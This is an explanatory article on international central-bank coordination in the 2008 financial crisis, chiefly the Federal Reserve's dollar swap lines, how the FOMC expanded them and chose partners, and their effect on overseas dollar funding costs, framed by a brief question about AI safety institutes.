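# Fast international coordination in the 2008 financial crisis and whether AI safety institutes could match it

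## Which financial networks existed before 2008, and what went wrong?

The global financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American mortgages and turned into a shortage of dollars for banks outside the United States. In the autumn of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, central banks lent each other hundreds of billions of dollars and cut interest rates together within days, without signing a treaty. Finance ministries and regulators worked over months and years, and some attempts to rescue banks that operated in several countries failed.

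Governments have since set up a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. How fast this network could act in an emergency is an open question. The 2008 financial crisis is relevant mainly because so much of the response depended on what the authorities had already built and on the kind of problem they faced.

### Central banks and their own money

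A central bank issues its country's currency, sets the short-term interest rate and lends to commercial banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the countries that use the euro. The American central bank is the Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates and authorises dealings with foreign central banks.

Lending to banks matters most in a panic. A bank funds loans that run for years with money that its depositors and lenders can reclaim quickly, so even a sound bank runs out of cash if everyone wants repayment at once. A lender of last resort is an institution, normally a central bank, that lends to solvent banks when nobody else will. A central bank can always make these loans because it creates the money by crediting the borrower's account. The English journalist Walter Bagehot wrote the classic account of the idea in 1873.

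A central bank can create only its own currency. The Bank of England, for example, can create pounds but not dollars. If British banks need dollars, it can draw on its foreign exchange reserves (the foreign money and securities it holds), but once those run out, it needs help from abroad. *The US dollar shortage in global banking and the international policy response* (McGuire and von Peter, 2009) treats this limit as the feature that separated the crisis from an ordinary domestic bank run. McGuire and von Peter are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks.

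### How European banks came to need dollars

From the start of 2000 to the end of 2007, the foreign claims of the world's large banks grew from $10 trillion to $34 trillion. European banks grew fastest, and much of what they bought was in dollars, including company loans, loans to hedge funds, and securities backed by American mortgages.

A German bank that has euro deposits and wants to buy a dollar bond can get the dollars in three ways. It can sell euros for them, but then it loses money if the dollar falls. It can borrow them. Or it can use a foreign exchange swap, in which it exchanges euros for dollars today and agrees to reverse the exchange later at a rate fixed now. Swaps were attractive because they removed the currency risk, but the bank still had to produce dollars on the day the swap ended, just as if it had borrowed them. Swaps were usually very short, with contracts of less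 than seven days making up 78% of turnover in 2007.

Banks held assets that might not mature for years and paid for them with borrowed dollars, on loans they had to renew every few days or months. Renewing the loans, which bankers call "rolling over", is routine until lenders refuse. The bank then has to sell the assets, probably at the same time as everyone else in its position.

McGuire and von Peter measured the exposure as a bank's dollar funding gap, its long-term dollar assets minus its long-term dollar liabilities. The bank must keep refinancing this amount until its investments mature. A bank with $100 million of long-term dollar loans and $40 million of long-term dollar deposits has a gap of $60 million. McGuire and von Peter used the type of counterparty as a proxy for maturity, which the banking statistics did not show. They counted business with companies, households and funds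 as long-term, and loans from other banks, deposits from central banks and swaps as short-term.

By that measure the major European banks had a gap of at least $1.0–1.2 trillion in mid-2007. They filled it with $432 billion from other banks, $386 billion from central banks and $315 billion through swaps. The estimate is a minimum because it counts as long-term roughly $1 trillion from money market funds, which pool savers' cash, lend it for short periods and can withdraw it quickly. Counting that money as short-term raises the gap to $2.0–2.2 trillion, and counting every non-bank liability as short-term gives an upper bound of $6.5 trillion. The width of this range reflects how little anyone could see. *The US dollar shortage in global banking* (McGuire and von Peter, 2009) gave an earlier version of the estimate, with a minimum of $1.1–1.3 trillion. When it was published in March 2009, central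 banks had been lending dollars to cover the gap for more than a year.

From August 2007 the suppliers of dollars pulled back. Banks became reluctant to lend to each other for longer than overnight, and the price of obtaining dollars through swaps rose. Some central banks in emerging markets withdrew the dollars they had placed with commercial banks, reportedly because their own banks needed them. After Lehman failed, money market funds stopped buying bank debt. Meanwhile, banks could not shrink their assets. Mortgage securities were hard to sell without large losses, customers drew on credit lines that banks had promised them, and banks took back investment vehicles they had kept off their balance sheets. European banks' dollar claims rose by $235 billion, or 3%, between mid-2007 and September 2008.

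American banks suffered too, but they had large dollar deposits and could borrow from the Federal Reserve. *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge, 2010) explains that foreign banks generally lacked such deposits. Some of their US branches could borrow from the Federal Reserve, but most foreign banks had to borrow at home because they kept their collateral there. A bank in Frankfurt could bring good securities to its own central bank, but only the Federal Reserve could create dollars.

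The usual measure of the trouble is the Libor-OIS spread, the gap between two interest rates. Libor was the rate at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another without collateral for a set period, such as three months. The overnight indexed swap (OIS) rate is a market measure of the expected overnight interest rate over the same period. If three-month Libor is 5.5% and the OIS rate is 5.0%, the spread is 0.5 percentage points, or 50 basis points. The borrower pays the extra half a point to be sure of keeping the money for three months, since an overnight lender can refuse to renew the loan the next day. A jump in the spread means that banks have become afraid to lend for longer than a night. Fleming and Klagge compared the dollar borrowing rates of the thirteen non-American banks on the Libor panel with those of its three American banks. The difference was practically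 zero until the beginning of August 2007, when it began to widen.

### Who was already meeting whom

The authorities that had to deal with this knew each other well. The governors of the BIS's member central banks met every two months, usually in Basel. According to *Organisation, governance and activities*, a chapter of the BIS's June 2008 annual report, more than thirty governors from industrial and emerging economies attended the main discussion of the world economy, and smaller groups met alongside it. The officials who ran the central banks' day-to-day market operations met separately as the Markets Committee, every two months and "whenever it is deemed useful". The governors talked in private, and Stefan Gerlach, a former BIS economist, told Swissinfo that they could complain about their finance ministers without fear of a leak. The BIS was set up under a 1930 treaty, but the treaty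 gave the governors' meetings no power to bind anybody.

Bank supervisors met in the Basel Committee. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of ten large economies (the G10) set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, disturbed currency markets abroad. It has met three or four times a year since. The committee decides by consensus. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a statement that its conclusions "were never intended to" have legal force, but countries have followed them anyway. In 1988 the committee asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the rule. Its replacement, Basel II, took longer. The committee proposed it in June 1999 and published it in June 2004, and members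 then brought it into force on their own timetables.

Neither group covered the whole financial system, and the Asian crisis of 1997–98 exposed the gap. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, the seven large industrial democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's Bundesbank, for a remedy. The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* describes the result, the Financial Stability Forum of 1999, which put finance ministries, central banks, regulators and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund in one room. Its purpose, as the BIS (1999) announced it, was to exchange information and cooperate in supervision. The full Forum normally met twice a year. Critics saw the weakness at once: the Bretton Woods Project's *Financial Stability Forum agreed* (1999) asked how a committee that met so seldom could monitor markets properly, and objected that developing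 countries had no seat. The Forum had no treaty and no legal personality. (The Financial Stability Board, which replaced it in 2009, became a legal entity only in 2013.)

At the political level above these bodies, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met several times a year. The G20 finance ministers' group, also created in response to the Asian crisis, included China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies and met once a year. The presidents and prime ministers of the G20 countries had never met as a group. Both the G7 and the G20 were informal, with no founding treaty or permanent staff, and their communiqués were at most politically binding.

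A treaty binds states in international law, and governments usually have to negotiate it, sign it and take it through their parliaments. The Basel Committee's standards are soft law, meaning agreed international rules that do not legally bind a country until it adopts them. The committee itself is a transnational regulatory network, in which officials of national agencies cooperate directly with their foreign counterparts without a treaty between their states. The governors' meetings also fit that description. The Forum fits it fairly well, though finance ministries sat there beside the agencies. The G7 and G20 fit it less well because ministers are politicians who answer to cabinets.

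Soft law doesn't need ratification, but each government still has to write it into its own law or regulations, which can take a long time, as the Basel II dates show. A network can act faster if its members agree to use powers they already hold, because they don't have to adopt any new rules.

### Swap lines from 1962 to 2001

Central banks had one long-standing arrangement of this quicker kind, the swap line. Under a swap line, two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange at the same rate. *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2014) traces the American network from its start in March 1962, when its purpose was unrelated to rescuing banks.

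At that time foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce, and by 1960 foreigners already held more dollars than the US gold stock could cover. The Swiss National Bank often received more dollars than it wanted. To stop it from asking for gold, the Federal Reserve drew Swiss francs on the swap line and used them to buy the unwanted dollars. The swap also gave the Swiss dollars in exchange for the francs, so they ended up with as many as before. But the Federal Reserve had now promised to take those dollars back at a guaranteed rate, so the Swiss would not lose money if the dollar fell and no longer had a reason to demand gold.

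The network grew from $900 million with nine countries' central banks at the end of 1962 to $11.7 billion with fourteen central banks by August 1971, when President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold. Foreign central banks used it too, drawing $15.3 billion over those years, more than half of it for Britain's defence of the pound. Announcing a larger line often calmed speculators just as effectively as drawing on it would have.

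After 1973 the Federal Reserve drew on the swap lines to borrow German marks to support the dollar. It stopped in 1980, partly because the Germans had begun to attach conditions, and every line except Mexico's fell out of use. The lines became a political liability in early 1995, when Congress refused the Clinton administration $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico and the administration turned to Treasury money and Federal Reserve swap lines instead. Several FOMC members feared that Congress would see this as a way around its decision. On 17 November 1998 the FOMC closed every line except those with Canada and Mexico.

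Two years earlier, a 1996 staff memorandum had recommended that the FOMC change or replace the lines so that the Federal Reserve could supply dollars to foreign central banks if their commercial banks' dollar funding was "suddenly (and unexpectedly) withdrawn", much as happened in August 2007. The FOMC nonetheless kept no permanent arrangement for this purpose and made temporary ones as needed. These included lines of up to $25 billion with nine central banks in case computers failed at the turn of the millennium (Wiggins and Metrick, 2015, *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C*).

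The Federal Reserve made its first real use of swap lines to get dollars to foreign commercial banks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Damage to offices and payment systems in New York had left some European banks unable to obtain the dollars they owed. According to *United States*, a case study by the Yale Program on Financial Stability, the FOMC met on each of the next three days. It approved $50 billion for the ECB on 12 September, an increase from $2 billion to $10 billion for the Bank of Canada on the 13th, and $30 billion for the Bank of England on the 14th. The chairman of the Federal Reserve and the president of the New York Fed were both abroad when the attacks happened.

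The ECB drew on its line the day the FOMC approved it, and the Federal Reserve (2001) told the public a day later. Each later drawing needed approval from the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, three senior FOMC members to whom the full committee can delegate decisions on swap lines. The ECB's debt peaked at $19.5 billion, and it repaid everything by 17 September. The other two central banks borrowed nothing, and the new lines expired after 30 days.

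The response was impressive, but it was an easy rehearsal for 2008. The cause was physical damage that engineers could repair, nobody doubted that the European banks were solvent, and the need passed within a week. Once the swap lines lapsed, the Federal Reserve again had none with any central bank in Europe or Asia.

### From August 2007 to Lehman Brothers

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three investment funds because it could no longer value their assets. Banks everywhere began to wonder what other banks were holding, and the Libor-OIS spread rose sharply. That month, the American market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that investment vehicles sold to finance mortgage securities, shrank by almost $200 billion.

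The spread eased in the autumn and climbed again from late November. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), written by three former US officials, describes how European banks that could not find dollars early in their own day rushed to borrow in New York's overnight market when it opened. This drove the rate up, and it fell sharply in the afternoon after the European banks had closed. The Federal Reserve, which is supposed to control that rate, was losing its ability to do so. On 12 December 2007 it announced new swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank.

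The two central banks suspended their dollar auctions early in 2008 because conditions had improved, then restarted them at the end of March after Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, collapsed. In April the Financial Stability Forum delivered the report the G7 ministers had requested on the causes of the turmoil, and the ministers endorsed it. The Basel Committee had been working on the danger of banks running short of cash since late 2006, before the crisis began, and published its new principles on the subject in September 2008.

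Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the Libor-OIS spread rose to record levels. The two swap lines then in place allowed for a total of $67 billion, while McGuire and von Peter later estimated the funding gap at $1 trillion or more.

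## How did the Federal Reserve's swap lines work?

A swap line let a foreign central bank obtain dollars from the Federal Reserve, up to a set limit. In each use of the line, called a drawing, the foreign central bank exchanged its own currency for dollars and lent the dollars to banks in its territory. The two central banks later reversed the exchange.

### One drawing, step by step

In an illustrative example with terms like those Sheets and colleagues describe for 2008, the ECB draws $10 billion for 84 days when one euro costs $1.40. It pays 2.5% interest, which is the OIS rate of 1.5% plus the Federal Reserve's usual 100 basis points.

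1. The Federal Reserve creates $10 billion by crediting the ECB's dollar account. In return, the ECB credits the Federal Reserve with euros of the same value. At $1.40 per euro, that is 10 ÷ 1.40, or about €7.14 billion.
2. The ECB offers the dollars to banks in the euro area for 84 days at 2.5%. A bank that wants $500 million applies for it and pledges securities as collateral.
3. After 84 days the banks repay the dollars with interest. Money markets count a year as 360 days, so the interest on the whole sum is $10 billion × 2.5% × 84/360, or about $58 million. The bank that borrowed $500 million pays $2.9 million of this.
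4. The ECB pays the Federal Reserve $10 billion plus the $58 million, and the Federal Reserve gives back the €7.14 billion.

The second exchange uses the original rate, so neither central bank gains or loses if the euro's value changes in the meantime. If the euro falls to $1.25, the €7.14 billion would be worth only $8.93 billion, but the ECB still owes $10 billion. If the euro rises to $1.50, the euros are worth $10.71 billion, and the Federal Reserve still has to return them.

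The ECB paid the Federal Reserve all the interest it earned from lending the dollars. It preferred this arrangement because it saw the crisis as an American one and wanted to appear as an agent distributing the Federal Reserve's money. The Federal Reserve paid no interest on the euros, and the contract required it to leave them at the ECB. Lending them out could have interfered with the ECB's control of euro interest rates.

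The foreign central bank carried the risk that a commercial bank would fail. In the example, if the bank that borrowed $500 million collapses, the ECB sells the collateral and takes any loss, and it still owes the Federal Reserve the full amount. The Federal Reserve loses money only if the ECB fails to pay and the euro has fallen. With the euro at $1.25, it would hold €7.14 billion, worth $1.07 billion less than the dollars it lent. Sheets and colleagues put this risk at "essentially zero". They helped design the programme, so they are not neutral, but the foreign central banks did repay everything with interest.

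Early in the crisis, Federal Reserve staff considered lending directly to banks abroad instead, with foreign central banks holding the collateral for the Federal Reserve. It would have had to judge the soundness of banks it barely knew, value securities in foreign currencies, and bear the risk of the loans itself. A swap line required an agreement with only one institution in each territory, the central bank, which already knew its banks and had rules for collateral. When the ECB (2007) announced its first dollar auctions, for example, it offered loans of 28 and 35 days to the banks it normally dealt with, against the collateral it normally accepted.

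At first the foreign central banks auctioned limited amounts of dollars. In October 2008 the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Swiss National Bank switched to fixed-rate tenders, lending banks as much as they requested, provided they had the collateral, at the overnight indexed swap (OIS) rate plus 100 basis points. Banks in the United States were paying less. According to the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*, the Fed's two latest domestic auctions had cleared at the OIS rate itself, because banks had bid for slightly less than was on offer.

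A European bank with an American branch therefore had a reason to borrow in New York if it had collateral there. Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed), told the FOMC that some of the weakest European banks had asked the Federal Reserve for more than their American collateral would cover. In those cases, he said, the Federal Reserve approached the central bank in the bank's home country and suggested that it provide the dollars against collateral held there.

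According to Sheets and colleagues, the Federal Reserve let its partners decide how to distribute the money, though it expected them to use open, market-based methods and could refuse any request to draw on a line. It made a notable exception to the expectation about methods for the Swiss National Bank, which drew on its line to help buy up to $60 billion of assets from one large Swiss bank.

### The first lines, December 2007

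The Federal Reserve had wanted a swap line with the ECB for some time before the ECB agreed to one. In the *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007*, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke explained that the ECB would accept dollars only as part of a broader operation. The ECB told the Fed that day that it was now interested, because the Fed was about to start a new domestic lending programme, the Term Auction Facility. When asked, Bernanke said the ECB would not take the swap line without the new programme.

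The Term Auction Facility was meant to reach banks that avoided the discount window, the Federal Reserve's ordinary channel for lending to banks. They feared that others would take borrowing there as a sign of weakness. In an auction, many banks would borrow at once, so none would seem desperate. The staff proposed loans of about 28 days and first auctions of up to $20 billion. They also proposed a six-month, $20 billion swap line that the ECB could draw in portions of up to $10 billion.

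Most of the argument that afternoon was about the domestic auctions. Stern and Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, thought the banks' main problem was losses and a shortage of capital, which more cash would not fix. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed worried that the auctions would look like panic, but had "no problem with the swap arrangement".

The main objection to the swap line came from William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, who asked why the ECB needed the Federal Reserve's dollars when it had large dollar reserves of its own. Nathan Sheets, the head of the Federal Reserve's international staff, answered that the euro area's central banks had about $200 billion in reserves, but that with a swap line the Federal Reserve would know the ECB's plans in advance and could control US interest rates more easily. Poole was not satisfied. He voted against the $4 billion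 line for the Swiss National Bank because the Swiss also had dollar reserves, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for 11 December 2007.

Poole had a reasonable case at the time. The proposed line for the ECB was a tenth of the euro area's reserves, and emergencies are one of the main reasons to hold reserves. Some officials also raised moral hazard, the danger that people take more risks when they expect a rescue. Foreign central banks that could count on American dollars might do less to prepare for the next crisis.

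The objection later looked weaker, at least for the ECB, which eventually drew more than $310 billion, more than it had in reserves. The other central banks never borrowed more than their reserves, so they could perhaps have managed on their own. The better reason to lend to them was to avoid the side effects of using those reserves. Reserves are mostly securities, which a central bank has to sell to get cash. If several had sold US government bonds at once, they might have disrupted that market as well. The sales would also have added no dollars to the system, because buyers would have paid with dollars that already existed, whereas drawing on a swap line creates new ones. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, made this distinction to the FOMC in November 2009, almost two years after Poole had asked his question.

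The first swap lines took about two weeks to deliver dollars. The FOMC approved the ECB's line on 6 December 2007, euro-area banks submitted their bids on the 17th, and they received the dollars on the 20th. The New York Fed reported that the ECB drew on its line twice before the end of the year and the Swiss National Bank once. Sheets and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve and its partners had very little experience of using swap lines for this purpose, but by September 2008 they had been using them this way for nine months.

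### The delegation of 16 September 2008

The FOMC met as scheduled on the morning after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The meeting began late, and without Geithner, because of trouble at the insurer AIG. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces the opening. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, reported that the most severe stress was probably in dollar funding for foreign banks. Overnight Libor stood at 6.44%, while the Federal Reserve's target for its own overnight rate was 2%. The day before, the actual rate had opened above 3%, climbed to 6% in the late morning and ended near zero.

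Bernanke asked for temporary authority to use swap lines as needed, saying, "I prefer not to put a limit on it." The authority would go to the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, which consisted of Bernanke, Geithner (as vice chairman of the FOMC) and Donald Kohn, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. Nobody had yet settled how large the lines should be. A University of Puget Sound blog quotes a question from the same meeting about whether a large fixed amount or an open limit would work better.

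According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), the FOMC voted unanimously that day to authorise the subcommittee to direct the New York Fed "as needed" to enlarge the existing swap lines and open new ones. The authority ran until 30 January 2009. Its stated purpose was to allow a flexible and prompt response to requests from foreign central banks.

From then on, three FOMC members could approve a swap line of any size, though they still had to reach agreement with each foreign central bank. In September 2001, the full committee had to meet to approve each line.

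The authority had an expiry date, and it was also limited to currencies on a list that the FOMC kept for the New York Fed's dealings. The New Zealand dollar was not on the list, so the FOMC had to add it in October before the subcommittee could open a line for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand.

### From $67 billion to no overall limit

The Federal Reserve announced the first new lines less than two days after the subcommittee received its authority. The announcement, made jointly with five other central banks at 3 a.m. New York time on 18 September, expanded the swap lines by $180 billion. Japan, Britain and Canada received lines for the first time in the crisis. The foreign central banks could now lend the dollars overnight as well as for the longer terms they had offered before.

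| Date | What changed | Total limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | ECB $20 billion, Swiss National Bank $4 billion | $24 billion |
| 15 September 2008 | Position when Lehman failed: ECB $55 billion, Swiss National Bank $12 billion | $67 billion |
| 18 September | New lines for Japan ($60 billion), Britain ($40 billion) and Canada ($10 billion); larger ones for the ECB and Switzerland | $247 billion |
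| 24 September | New lines for Australia and Sweden ($10 billion each), Denmark and Norway ($5 billion each) | $277 billion |
| 26 September | ECB up $10 billion, Swiss National Bank up $3 billion | $290 billion |
| 29 September | All nine lines doubled or tripled | $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | Caps removed for the ECB, Britain, Japan and Switzerland | No overall limit |
| 28 October | New Zealand $15 billion; Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore $30 billion each | No overall limit |

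At 2 a.m. on 26 September, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced larger swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. The increase gave them more dollars to lend over the end of September, because banks want extra cash at the end of a quarter.

Three days later the Federal Reserve more than doubled the total. *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* shows how quickly the Fed acted. The call started at 9 a.m., and Dudley planned to announce the new amounts at 10. Three of the officials who briefed the committee that morning had worked through the night. Bernanke said the subcommittee already had the power to act, but he wanted the full committee to vote because the increase was so large. Dudley said the foreign central banks had asked for bigger lines "with some encouragement on our part". The Bank of Japan had not yet confirmed. All ten voting members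 approved the increase, and Dudley left to prepare the announcement.

Dudley said that the foreign central banks might draw far less than the new limits allowed, depending on market conditions. The limits were set high partly to reassure lenders that dollars would be available well into 2009. The three-month Libor-OIS spread had passed 200 basis points the previous Friday, and banks were doing almost all their lending overnight. "Obviously, things are breaking, even with all the tools that we've rolled out," Dudley told the committee. Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed, asked what could go wrong for the Federal Reserve. Bernanke replied that the Fed faced no credit risk, because it was lending to other central banks.

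The FOMC also extended the subcommittee's authority to 30 April 2009. Foreign central banks wanted to offer three-month loans to fund their banks past the end of the year, and some of those loans would have run beyond the original expiry date in January.

### Why the caps could come off in October

The Federal Reserve could create unlimited dollars, but in September 2008 doing so would have meant losing control of its interest rate. When a foreign bank borrowed dollars and spent them, the money ended up in some bank's account at the Federal Reserve. Bankers call these balances reserves, which are different from a country's foreign exchange reserves. Banks with more reserves than they need lend them to other banks overnight. If every bank had too many, the overnight rate would fall towards zero, below the FOMC's target of 2%.

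During the first year of the crisis, the Federal Reserve offset its emergency loans by selling government bonds, which took the same amount of money back out of the banks. After Lehman failed, the loans became too large for this, so the Treasury borrowed from investors and left the proceeds in its account at the Federal Reserve, where banks could not use them. Dudley said on the 29 September call that this programme would reach $400 billion that week. The programme could not continue indefinitely, because the law limits how much the Treasury may borrow.

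Congress solved the problem a few days later. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, best known for creating a $700 billion fund to rescue American banks, also let the Federal Reserve pay interest on reserves immediately. Banks have little reason to lend reserves to each other for less than the Federal Reserve pays them, so the overnight rate should stay up even when reserves are plentiful. The Federal Reserve began paying interest on 9 October, and the announcement that the four largest swap lines would have no caps followed on 13–14 October.

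Paying interest on reserves worked imperfectly. In late October the overnight rate was still below target, partly because some institutions with accounts at the Federal Reserve could not legally receive the interest. But the Federal Reserve no longer had to match every dollar it lent with a dollar withdrawn. Sheets and colleagues treat the earlier limits on its balance sheet as a real constraint on the swap lines. So the swap lines needed no treaty, but the largest step in their expansion depended on a new American law that Congress was passing for other reasons.

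Drawings rose from $62 billion in mid-September to about $500 billion at the end of October and peaked at more than $580 billion in mid-December. The ECB accounted for more than $310 billion of the peak, the Bank of Japan for more than $125 billion, the Bank of England for $50 billion and the Swiss National Bank for $16 billion. The total never reached the $620 billion allowed on 29 September, but the individual caps set then would have limited the ECB to $240 billion and the Bank of Japan to $120 billion.

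### The four emerging economies

After Lehman failed, the FOMC had little debate about swap lines to rich countries. It approved New Zealand's on 28 October without discussion. The same afternoon, it argued at length about lines for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore.

Mexico had made its request earlier that month, when Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of its central bank, approached Federal Reserve officials at the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Several large Mexican companies had bet against a rise in the dollar and were losing heavily as it rose. Ortiz said that Mexico would meet those losses from its own reserves. He wanted a swap line mainly to strengthen confidence, and in case dollars ran short towards the end of the year. Mexico already had a $3 billion line under a 1990s agreement with the United States and Canada, but the Federal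 Reserve's staff wanted a separate one with stricter conditions.

Sheets, who presented the proposal, gave three reasons for choosing these countries. First, they were important to the world economy. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea each had a national income of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre. Second, they had followed sound policies, so their trouble seemed to have come from abroad. Third, a swap line was likely to help them.

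Each line was for $30 billion, but the conditions were tighter than those for rich countries. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) for the October meeting set out the main condition, which was that the Foreign Currency Subcommittee could approve drawings of up to $5 billion at a time. The borrower also had to announce publicly that it had drawn and explain how it had distributed the dollars. These countries kept much of their foreign exchange reserves at the New York Fed, and the Federal Reserve obtained "set-off rights" that let it take what it was owed from a country's account there if the country failed to repay.

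Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, pointed out that a country about to default could get around this protection by emptying its account first. Sheets agreed, but said the country would have to move quickly because no drawing could last more than three months.

Lacker suggested closing the gap by lending against the countries' US government bonds through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the borrower hands over a security and buys it back later. The ECB had made a similar arrangement with Hungary. A repo would have been safer for the Federal Reserve and would have let the countries raise cash from their reserves without having to sell assets during the panic.

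The objections were mostly about status. Kohn feared that asking for such collateral would suggest doubts about the four central banks, and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed called it an insult. A swap line would put these countries on much the same footing as Canada or Sweden, which was part of its appeal to them. Bernanke added that changing the design would mean renegotiating everything, and he hoped to announce the lines the next day together with the IMF. The committee kept the swap lines, although it might well have chosen repos with more time.

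Stern asked, as Poole had before, why these countries shouldn't sell some of their US government bonds, since investors were desperate for them. "What are reserves for if they don't use them in these circumstances?" he said. Kohn answered that they were already using their reserves, and that if they sold large amounts of the American mortgage agency bonds they also owned, they could push up the cost of mortgages in the United States. Geithner thought the four countries were in some ways safer partners than the Europeans, because they had built up dollar reserves, while European governments had let their banks run up enormous dollar debts without any plan for a crisis like this.

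### What to leave to the IMF

Lending to countries in difficulty is normally the IMF's job, but the Federal Reserve's staff gave two reasons for the Federal Reserve to lend to these four countries itself. First, the IMF could lend about $250 billion in total, and the four lines together came to $120 billion, almost half of that. If the Federal Reserve lent to the largest countries, the IMF would have more for the rest. Second, the four countries did not want to go to the IMF, because its loans usually require policy changes and suggest to investors that a country is in trouble.

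The IMF was about to approve a new facility with much lighter conditions. Sheets told the committee that a week earlier he would have said there was "no way" the IMF could create one so quickly. He and his co-authors later suggested that the IMF hurried because it had learned of the Federal Reserve's plans. Bernanke had spoken that morning to Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's managing director, and they had agreed to present the two schemes as complementary.

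Several FOMC members counted on the new IMF facility to lend to the countries that the Federal Reserve turned away. Geithner and Kohn both said it made the choice of four countries easier to defend. But no country borrowed from it, because governments were deterred by its conditions, though these were light, and by the stigma of going to the IMF. The argument that refused countries could borrow elsewhere was therefore weaker than it seemed at the meeting.

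Plosser called the plan "a very slippery slope" and imagined other central banks joining forces to demand the same treatment. Lacker worried that if nobody knew whether more lines would follow, investors might start guessing which countries the Federal Reserve would support and abandon the others. Sheets replied that the press release would list the criteria behind the choice. Rosengren had earlier raised the risk of stigma for countries left out. Sheets did not consider this a major concern, because observers already ranked the four chosen countries at the top of the emerging economies and the lines would only confirm that view.

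Federal Reserve staff also consulted officials at the Treasury and the State Department, and Bernanke spoke to the two secretaries, Henry Paulson and Condoleezza Rice. They agreed that these were the right four countries and that the Federal Reserve probably should not add more. Their departments warned that a longer list would bring further requests and political pressure. Plosser disliked this consultation too, because he was not sure the State Department's views should help decide which central banks received dollars.

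All ten voting members supported the lines, Plosser and Stern reluctantly, but they did not let the subcommittee decide on lines for other emerging economies. Geithner wanted it to have that power because such decisions sometimes had to be quick, and Randall Kroszner, a member of the Board, was willing to allow it. Most of those who spoke on the matter wanted any new country to come before the full committee, and Bernanke accepted this. The FOMC had delegated freely when the partners were familiar and the terms were standard, but it took the power back when it had to judge which countries deserved help.

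### Countries that did not receive a line

Iceland, whose three large banks failed in October 2008, asked for a line of $1 billion to $2 billion. The Fed refused, and this is the only refusal that Sheets explained to the FOMC in detail. The banking system's debts were about $170 billion, many times the size of the economy, and depositors and lenders had lost confidence in the banks themselves. The staff recommended against a line because $2 billion would have been "very little ammunition" against a run on that scale. Iceland also approached the ECB, and by the end of October it was going through an IMF programme.

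This was a sensible use of the third test, whether a line would help. A much larger line might have stopped the run, but if the banks had turned out to be insolvent, their central bank would have had little chance of repaying the Federal Reserve.

The test of size is harder to defend, because the Federal Reserve applied it unevenly. Denmark, Norway and New Zealand all received swap lines, though their economies were far smaller than Mexico's, Brazil's or South Korea's. Staff described them as advanced economies and did not ask whether they were large enough to matter to the world. For emerging economies, Sheets used a rough size cutoff of $1 trillion and admitted that any such cutoff had "an element of arbitrariness". He thought India had the next-best claim, but said its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world.

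Other governments had already asked for swap lines when Fisher inquired about them on 28 October. Sheets named several, but the Federal Reserve blacked out the names before publishing the transcript. Sheets and colleagues cite the economist Eswar Prasad, who reports that Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic all sought lines without success. Fisher thought a case could be made for Chile. The staff wanted the emerging economies of Europe to turn to the ECB.

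The Federal Reserve never extended swap lines to a fifth emerging economy. Kohn said in 2014 that choosing among them had been "uncomfortable" for the FOMC, because it had to judge the soundness of other countries' policies and how many dollars their banks needed. With the ECB and the Bank of Japan, the FOMC had left most of those judgements to the foreign central bank.

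## Did the swap lines do what they were meant to do?

The swap lines were meant to make dollars affordable for foreign banks, and dollars did become cheaper to borrow abroad after October 2008. But governments were rescuing banks and guaranteeing their debts in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much the swap lines contributed. The clearest evidence comes from a small change to the price of the lines in 2011.

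### The price of dollars abroad

A European bank that cannot borrow dollars directly can borrow euros and exchange them for dollars through a foreign exchange swap. If the euros cost 4% and the terms of the swap add 1.5 percentage points, the bank pays 5.5% for its dollars. If other banks can borrow dollars directly at 5%, the European bank pays a premium of 50 basis points.

This premium is normally close to zero, because anyone who can borrow dollars at 5% can make an easy profit by lending them through swaps at 5.5%, and competition among such lenders closes the gap. Economists call this covered interest parity, and the premium measures how far the market has departed from it.

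Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu (2011), in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs*, found that the premium on dollars obtained with euros passed 400 basis points in October 2008. The largest swap lines, at 100 basis points over the OIS rate, were much cheaper. As markets recovered, that price encouraged banks to borrow elsewhere. Lending through the lines fell from its December 2008 peak to less than $100 billion by June 2009, and to less than $1 billion when the lines expired on 1 February 2010. The banks that kept using them longest tended to be weaker ones, which private lenders still charged more.

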